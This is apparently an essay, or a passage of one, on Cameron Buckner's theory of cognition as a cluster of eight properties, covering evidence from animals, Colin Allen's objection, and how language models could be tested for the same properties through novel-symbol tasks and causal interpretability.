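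Octopuses and bees have no hippocampus, but octopuses can solve sophisticated problems, and bees can learn about combinations of cues as well as single ones. According to Buckner, several forms of flexibility occur together in these animals and depend on the vertical lobe in octopuses and the mushroom bodies in bees. Researchers who study these structures say their architecture resembles that of the medial temporal lobes.

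The insect evidence that Lefebvre and Sol review supports a similar conclusion. Honeybees, which live in complex societies, and cockroaches, which are opportunists, have elaborately folded mushroom bodies, while specialists such as ladybirds and dung beetles have simpler ones. But an insect's way of life is only indirect evidence of how flexibly it learns.

Whether the resemblance is close enough depends on how one describes the mechanism. A description that included the fine anatomy of the mammalian hippocampus would exclude octopuses, while one that required only many connected cells would include almost any brain. Buckner suggests that existing mathematical models of the medial temporal lobes may offer the right level of detail, but he leaves the question open. He allows that octopuses and insects may remain borderline cases, as mercury is among metals. The case for including them would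 be stronger if disabling the octopus's vertical lobe or the insect's mushroom bodies removed several of the eight properties together but left simple conditioning intact.

### When an associative model is deflationary

Buckner applies the same reasoning to models. Frank and colleagues offered their 2003 model of the transitive inference test as a simpler alternative to the idea that an animal chooses B over D by reasoning. In the model, the animal picks the item with the higher associative value. B has a higher value than D because stimuli pass some of their value to others that have appeared with them.

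For example, suppose each item starts with a value equal to the share of its trials on which it was the rewarded choice, which is 1 for A, 0.5 for B, C and D, and 0 for E. Suppose each item then gains a tenth of the average starting value of the items it appeared with. B appeared with A and C, whose average is 0.75, so its value rises to 0.575. D appeared with C and E, whose average is 0.25, so its value rises to only 0.525. The animal would then prefer B to D without using a rule about the order of the items.

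Buckner nevertheless holds that Frank's model describes a cognitive process. Its network, based on the anatomy of the medial temporal lobes, forms conjunctive representations, which stand for a combination of stimuli as a unit. Buckner argues that an animal with such a network should also show many other forms of flexibility.

Whenever an associative model passes a test for cognition, as the extended comparator model did, Buckner can reply that it must be a model of cognition. This reply is falsifiable only because it predicts how the same mechanism would do on other tests. If Frank's network could not handle reversals or changes of context, or if animals that chose B over D were rigid in every other respect, the model would be deflationary. Buckner reports no simulations of such tests, so the claim that the model is a model of cognition is still a prediction.

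A truly deflationary model would pass the test with a mechanism that could not produce the other properties in the cluster. In the arithmetic above, for instance, value could pass from A to B through a simple link between them, without any representation of the pair as a unit. Buckner classes such links as non-cognitive.

Experimenters could tell the two mechanisms apart with a problem in which a light brings food, a tone brings food, and the light and tone together bring nothing. An animal that adds up the values of separate stimuli cannot solve this, because the pair's total will always be higher than the value of either stimulus alone, but an animal that represents the pair as a unit can learn that the pair brings no food. If animals chose B over D but consistently failed problems like this one, the deflationary explanation of their choice would look much stronger.

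The theory is harder to refute than a verdict on any one animal. Buckner's method lets researchers drop properties from the list, but the paper does not specify how many they could drop before the theory failed. It also leaves open whether the shared mechanism is a brain region or a pattern of connections. The sceptic would be right, however, if every property turned out to have its own cause.

### Radios and wing mirrors

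The philosopher Colin Allen grants that the properties may cluster and even share mechanisms, but doubts that this is important. He pointed out in 2017 that radios, electronic fuel injection and adjustable wing mirrors also occur together in cars for a reason, and that they share an electrical system. Cognitive abilities may occur together for reasons that are no more profound. Allen also thinks that calling cognition a natural kind gives scientists no particular guidance, because they could apply the label only after doing the research.

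Allen prefers what he calls "relaxed pluralism", which lets scientists use the word "cognition" in different ways while they build rigorous models of particular abilities, such as memory and decision-making. Biologists have done very well without an agreed definition of life. Scientists can also apply a model to different systems without agreeing on what counts as cognition. For example, one model of how groups of neurons reach a decision by inhibiting one another also helps explain how a swarm of honeybees chooses between nest sites.

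The car example shows that a shared cause is not enough. A flat battery stops both the radio and the electric mirrors, but a mechanic learns almost nothing about the mirrors by studying the radio. If the medial temporal lobes merely kept the rest of the brain running, as a battery does, their role in the eight properties would be just as uninteresting. But then damage to them should also impair simple conditioning, whereas on Hirsh's account rats with a damaged hippocampus still respond to stimuli out of habit. Buckner's hypothesis is also more specific than Allen's comparison suggests. He proposes that the different forms of flexibility all depend on encoding relations between stimuli, so discoveries about how an animal learns an order should help explain how it learns about contexts.

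Buckner's theory also gives someone who studies only transitive inference a reason to test the same animals on reversals or changes of context, and it predicts that animals that do well on one test will tend to do well on the others. The correlations found so far make this a weak prediction. With a correlation of 0.185, an animal that scores one standard deviation above average on one test is expected to score less than a fifth of a standard deviation above average on another.

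The lesion studies offer better support for a shared mechanism. If damage to one region regularly removed most of the eight properties and left habits intact, scientists would need some word for what the animals had lost. They would need it even though Allen could accept the results as facts about the hippocampus without mentioning cognition.

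## How to judge a machine by the same criterion

In the closing paragraph of the 2015 paper, Buckner writes that an artificial agent could have cognition if its representations were flexible in the right ways, because there need be nothing "magic" about brains beyond their workings. He warns that building such an agent would involve more constraints than people might suppose, such as the limits on signalling in real brains. He does not test a machine in the paper or go into what one would need.

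*From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (Buckner 2023) argues that recent neural networks make it more plausible that humans, animals and perhaps machines can think rationally without innate concepts. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner 2021) warns against comparing machines unfairly with humans, and *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) discusses what counts as evidence of a machine's abilities. Neither of the last two works cites the 2015 paper or uses its eight properties, but their advice on method fits the theory well.

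### Fair comparisons

Buckner's main worry is "anthropofabulation", his word for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of how humans perform. Critics complain, for instance, that neural networks need far more examples than people do. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against versions of itself, whereas its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, an earlier draft of the 2021 paper, Buckner replies that people get more examples than common sense suggests. He estimates that human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, so ten minutes with a new toy provides at least 6,000 images. The brain may also replay the experience many times during sleep. Buckner thinks it might be fair to count those ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples.

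Counting every image Lee saw narrows the gap between his experience and AlphaGo's but may not close it. AlphaGo played 2,000 times as many games as Lee could have, and every position it processed should then count too. But the total matters less to the property cluster theory than it seems, because speed in Buckner's sense means learning a new problem quickly, and Harlow's monkeys also needed a lot of practice before they could do that.

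Researchers should also give humans and machines the same options. Networks that classify pictures have confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, but they had to pick a label from a list, so these errors may not show a failure of class formation. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone found that people who also had to choose from a list could guess the networks' labels with high accuracy. A fair test of whether a network draws a firm boundary around a category would let it answer "none of these".

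Asking a machine how it solved a problem will not reveal what process it used. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of this reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right. People's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable too. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers gave participants an option they had not chosen, and most of them readily explained why they had chosen it.

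### Which process, and what counts as evidence

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Buckner's theory classifies processes, so it applies to each process in the model rather than to the model as a whole. When a model completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", it may rely on a link between those particular words. Solving an unfamiliar puzzle may take a procedure that works whatever the words are, which is a better candidate for cognition.

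A tester also has to specify which kind of learning they are testing. Training gradually adjusts the strengths of the model's connections over a vast number of examples. After training, the model can still learn from the text it is given, sometimes from a single example, without changing those strengths.

Millière and Buckner stress the difference between performance (how well a system does on a test) and competence (the underlying ability). A model may do well because the test items were in its training data, or because a superficial pattern happens to correlate with the right answers. They therefore recommend testing models on unfamiliar items under carefully controlled conditions.

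Failure can also mislead. In 2022, researchers found that standard networks failed almost completely when they had to build sentence structures absent from their training. Later researchers argued that quirks in the test's format partly caused this, and the networks did significantly better without those quirks. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give a simpler example in *Deflating Deflationism*. Language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but this is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning, because they receive the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of letter by letter.

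### A learning-set task with new symbols

Suppose a researcher turns Harlow's learning-set task into text. Each problem has two made-up symbols, such as "vop" and "dax". On each trial, the model picks one and is told whether it was right. The same symbol is right for six trials, and then a new pair replaces it. The model's connection weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from how it processes the text so far.

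Trial 1 is again a guess, right about 50% of the time. Trial 2 is more informative, especially after a wrong first choice:

| Strategy | Trial 2 after a right first choice | Trial 2 after a wrong first choice | Trial 2 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess every time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always repeat the first choice | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Repeat a right choice, guess after a wrong one | 100% | 50% | 75% |
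| Repeat a right choice, switch after a wrong one | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A system that has learned the rule should score near 100% from trial 2 onwards. With 100 problems, a system that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the researcher could easily tell the two apart.

New symbols do not make the task new, because the model has probably read about Harlow's experiment. The researcher could therefore change the rule so that the right symbol alternates from trial to trial. A model that stuck to the usual strategy would get trial 2 wrong every time, but one that could learn a new kind of problem should improve after a few pairs of symbols.

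In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind gave a learning-set test, a version of Harlow's task, to a reinforcement-learning network, which learns from rewards. Practising on a series of problems to get better at learning new ones is now called meta-learning. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) presents it as a possible remedy for networks that generalise poorly.

Millière and Buckner describe an influential 2023 study in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many randomly generated tasks so that it would learn to work out the rules of a new miniature language from a few examples. On new instructions it was as accurate as people and made similar mistakes. Critics found that it still failed on slight variations, such as tasks that needed more repetitions than any in its training.

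*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests it on others, such as Mastermind and a maze. The games differ so much that carrying over a fixed strategy would not work. This makes the test more demanding than Harlow's, in which every problem had the same solution.

Language models have also been tested for other properties. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which they matched people on analogies, the kind of problem that Premack gave to Sarah the chimpanzee. For inhibition, Guangfu Hao, Frederic Alexandre and Shan Yu reported in 2025 that language models with vision showed human-level flexibility on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out a rule for sorting cards and abandon it when it changes without warning. But the test is famous, so a model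 may have learned from its training data that the rule will change. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) extends this kind of test to AI agents.

These results come from different systems doing different tasks, whereas Buckner's theory requires several properties in one process. The made-up symbols could help test for these properties together. To test inhibition, the researcher could reverse which symbol is right halfway through a problem. To test context-sensitivity, the researcher could make the right symbol depend on a word at the top of the page. To test monotonic integration, the researcher could use symbols as the items in the five-item test of transitive inference.

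### Do the properties rise and fall together?

One approach is to compare many models, as psychologists compare many animals. In 2023, Ryan Burnell, Han Hao and colleagues compared 29 language models on 27 tasks. They needed three factors, rather than one, to explain the scores, and identified them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

Correlations between abilities are even harder to interpret across models than across animals, because larger models with more training tend to do better at almost everything. If two abilities each had a correlation of 0.8 with model size and were otherwise unrelated, they would have a correlation of 0.64 with each other. That is much higher than the average of 0.185 in the animal studies, but it would not be evidence of a shared mechanism beyond size.

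Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing models of the same size and training. They can also save copies of one model during training and check whether the properties appear at about the same time. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that tracked a network in this way as it learned to trace the values of variables through short programs. The network began with shortcuts tied to particular content and later developed a general procedure. If reversal, context and order all improved when a procedure like this appeared, the case for a shared cause would be much stronger.

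### Looking inside the model

Causal interpretability provides more direct evidence. Researchers change a network's internal states and observe the effect on its behaviour, much as neuroscientists study animals with brain damage. Unlike neuroscientists, they can alter a single state and then restore it.

A model that continues the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Researchers can train a simple program to tell from the model's internal states whether the subject is singular or plural. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. When researchers erased such information, the models became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so the models had been using it.

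In the symbol task, the researcher would look for the states that record which symbol was right and swap them. If the model then chose the other symbol, that would show that those states guide its choice. The researcher could then disable the components that produce those states and repeat all the tests. If the properties share a cause, the model should get worse at reversals, contexts and orders together but still complete "Curiosity killed the cat".

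The last step is important because a network can use an internal representation without having a unified mechanism. For example, researchers could read the state of the board from the activity of Othello-GPT, a network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. When they flipped a square in this internal board, the network's next move changed to fit. But later work suggested that the network relied on many separate and sometimes conflicting rules. If each of the eight properties came from its own collection of rules, the properties would not form a natural kind.

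In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) offer the broadest recent evidence on how language models are organised. They studied six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in the domains of language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they compared problems with slightly altered versions of the same problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the answer. The most important 0.1% of neurons for each task overlapped by 12.9% on average between tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

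They also replaced the activity of these neurons with their activity from the altered problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. GPT-2, a much weaker model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else.

This is weaker support than it looks for the sceptic who thinks that cognition is a collection of unrelated abilities. The four domains are not Buckner's eight properties, and context-sensitivity, for example, might matter in all four. The overlap between domains is also well above chance, since two random selections of 0.1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.1% at most, though some of the shared neurons may just help to produce an answer in any task.

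A bigger limitation is that Han and colleagues measured neurons in the layers that process each token separately, and did not measure attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. If the shared cause is the encoding of relations, as Buckner proposes for animals, attention is the more obvious place to look.

Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can form a general circuit for judging logical arguments, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when a conclusion is hard to believe. In the 2015 paper, Buckner cites similar competition between an animal's memory systems as strong evidence that the systems are separate. By the same reasoning, a language model may contain both cognitive and non-cognitive processes, and a wrong answer may show only which of them produced it.

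### If the properties have a different cause

If a language model had a process with most of the eight properties, and a mechanism inside the model explained why they occurred together, that mechanism might still be very different from any in an animal. Buckner does not discuss whether such a process would be cognition, so any answer is an extrapolation from his definition.

On that definition, a machine and an animal that behave alike belong to the same kind only if they share a mechanism. Jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, look alike and carvers use both, but their chemical compositions differ. Likewise, if a machine's flexibility had a wholly different cause from an animal's, the two would be different kinds, even if the machine were just as capable.

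As with the octopus, whether the cause is different depends on how much detail one includes in describing it. A reasonable description would leave out the anatomy of the hippocampus but require more than the ability to handle relations, which a spreadsheet also has. One candidate is a mechanism that quickly links things that occur together and makes the combination available for many purposes.

Attention comes close to this. For each token, it combines information from the other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In his 2023 book, Buckner quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic on "induction heads", parts of the attention mechanism that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B when A appears again. They also contribute to more abstract behaviour, such as translation, where the second A only resembles the first.

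Unlike animals, an ordinary language model has no equivalent of memory consolidation, and it loses what it picked up in a conversation unless developers store that information or train the model again. This difference would count against treating animals and language models as one kind if long-term storage helped to explain why the eight properties go together. But Buckner's explanation relies mainly on how animals first encode relations.

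Researchers can best judge whether a level of description is right by what it lets them predict. For example, if a language model orders its symbols as animals seem to order items, it should show a symbolic distance effect and be more confident about pairs that are further apart in the order. Confidence is a plausible substitute for reaction time because Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that models were less confident on the reasoning problems that took people longer. If many such findings carried over between animals and machines, researchers would have good reason to put their processes in one kind, but if few did, the description would be too loose to be useful.

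Another doubt is that the eight properties might go together in a model trained on human text only because they go together in the people who wrote it. This origin alone does not rule out cognition, since octopuses and mammals also evolved their mechanisms separately. But if the model had learned a separate trick for each property, the shared cause would be in the writers and not in a process inside the model.

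A model that handles only text has no chance to show multi-modality, so under Buckner's rule a tester should record that property as untested. This stretches the rule a little, because the obstacle is in the model and changing the task would not remove it. The tester could present a fact in a table and ask about it in prose, but both would reach the model as text, so success would be weak evidence of multi-modality. Testers can properly test models that accept pictures and sound, for example by asking them to match a voice to a face.

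### Two quicker verdicts

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue without any of this testing that sophisticated language models are full cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from everyday observations, such as that a model answers questions, and refuse to start from the low-level details of how the models work or from an existing theory of mind. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so a good reason to accept the observation is also a good reason to accept that the model has beliefs and intentions.

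On Buckner's theory, the everyday observation is much weaker evidence of cognition, because very different processes can produce the same answer. Cappelen and Dever could reply that people credit one another with beliefs without inspecting each other's brains, but people already have good reason to think that other human brains work like their own. They know much less about how far language models work like human brains, so unfamiliar tests and evidence about internal processes matter more for machines.

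At the other extreme, some critics dismiss language models as mere next-token predictors. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy". These critics treat the goal of a model's initial training as a complete description of what the trained model does, and they ignore the later training for other goals. By the same reasoning, animals would do nothing but reproduce, because natural selection favours reproduction.

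Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call such dismissals "Justaism". They object that people who say a model is "just" something simple often do not specify which critical capacities it lacks, or show that it lacks them. This demand is fair, and some sceptics meet it by claiming that language models succeed on problems similar to their training examples but do not generalise reliably beyond them. A researcher can test that claim, for example by checking whether a model that does well on the ordinary symbol task can also learn the version in which the right answer alternates.
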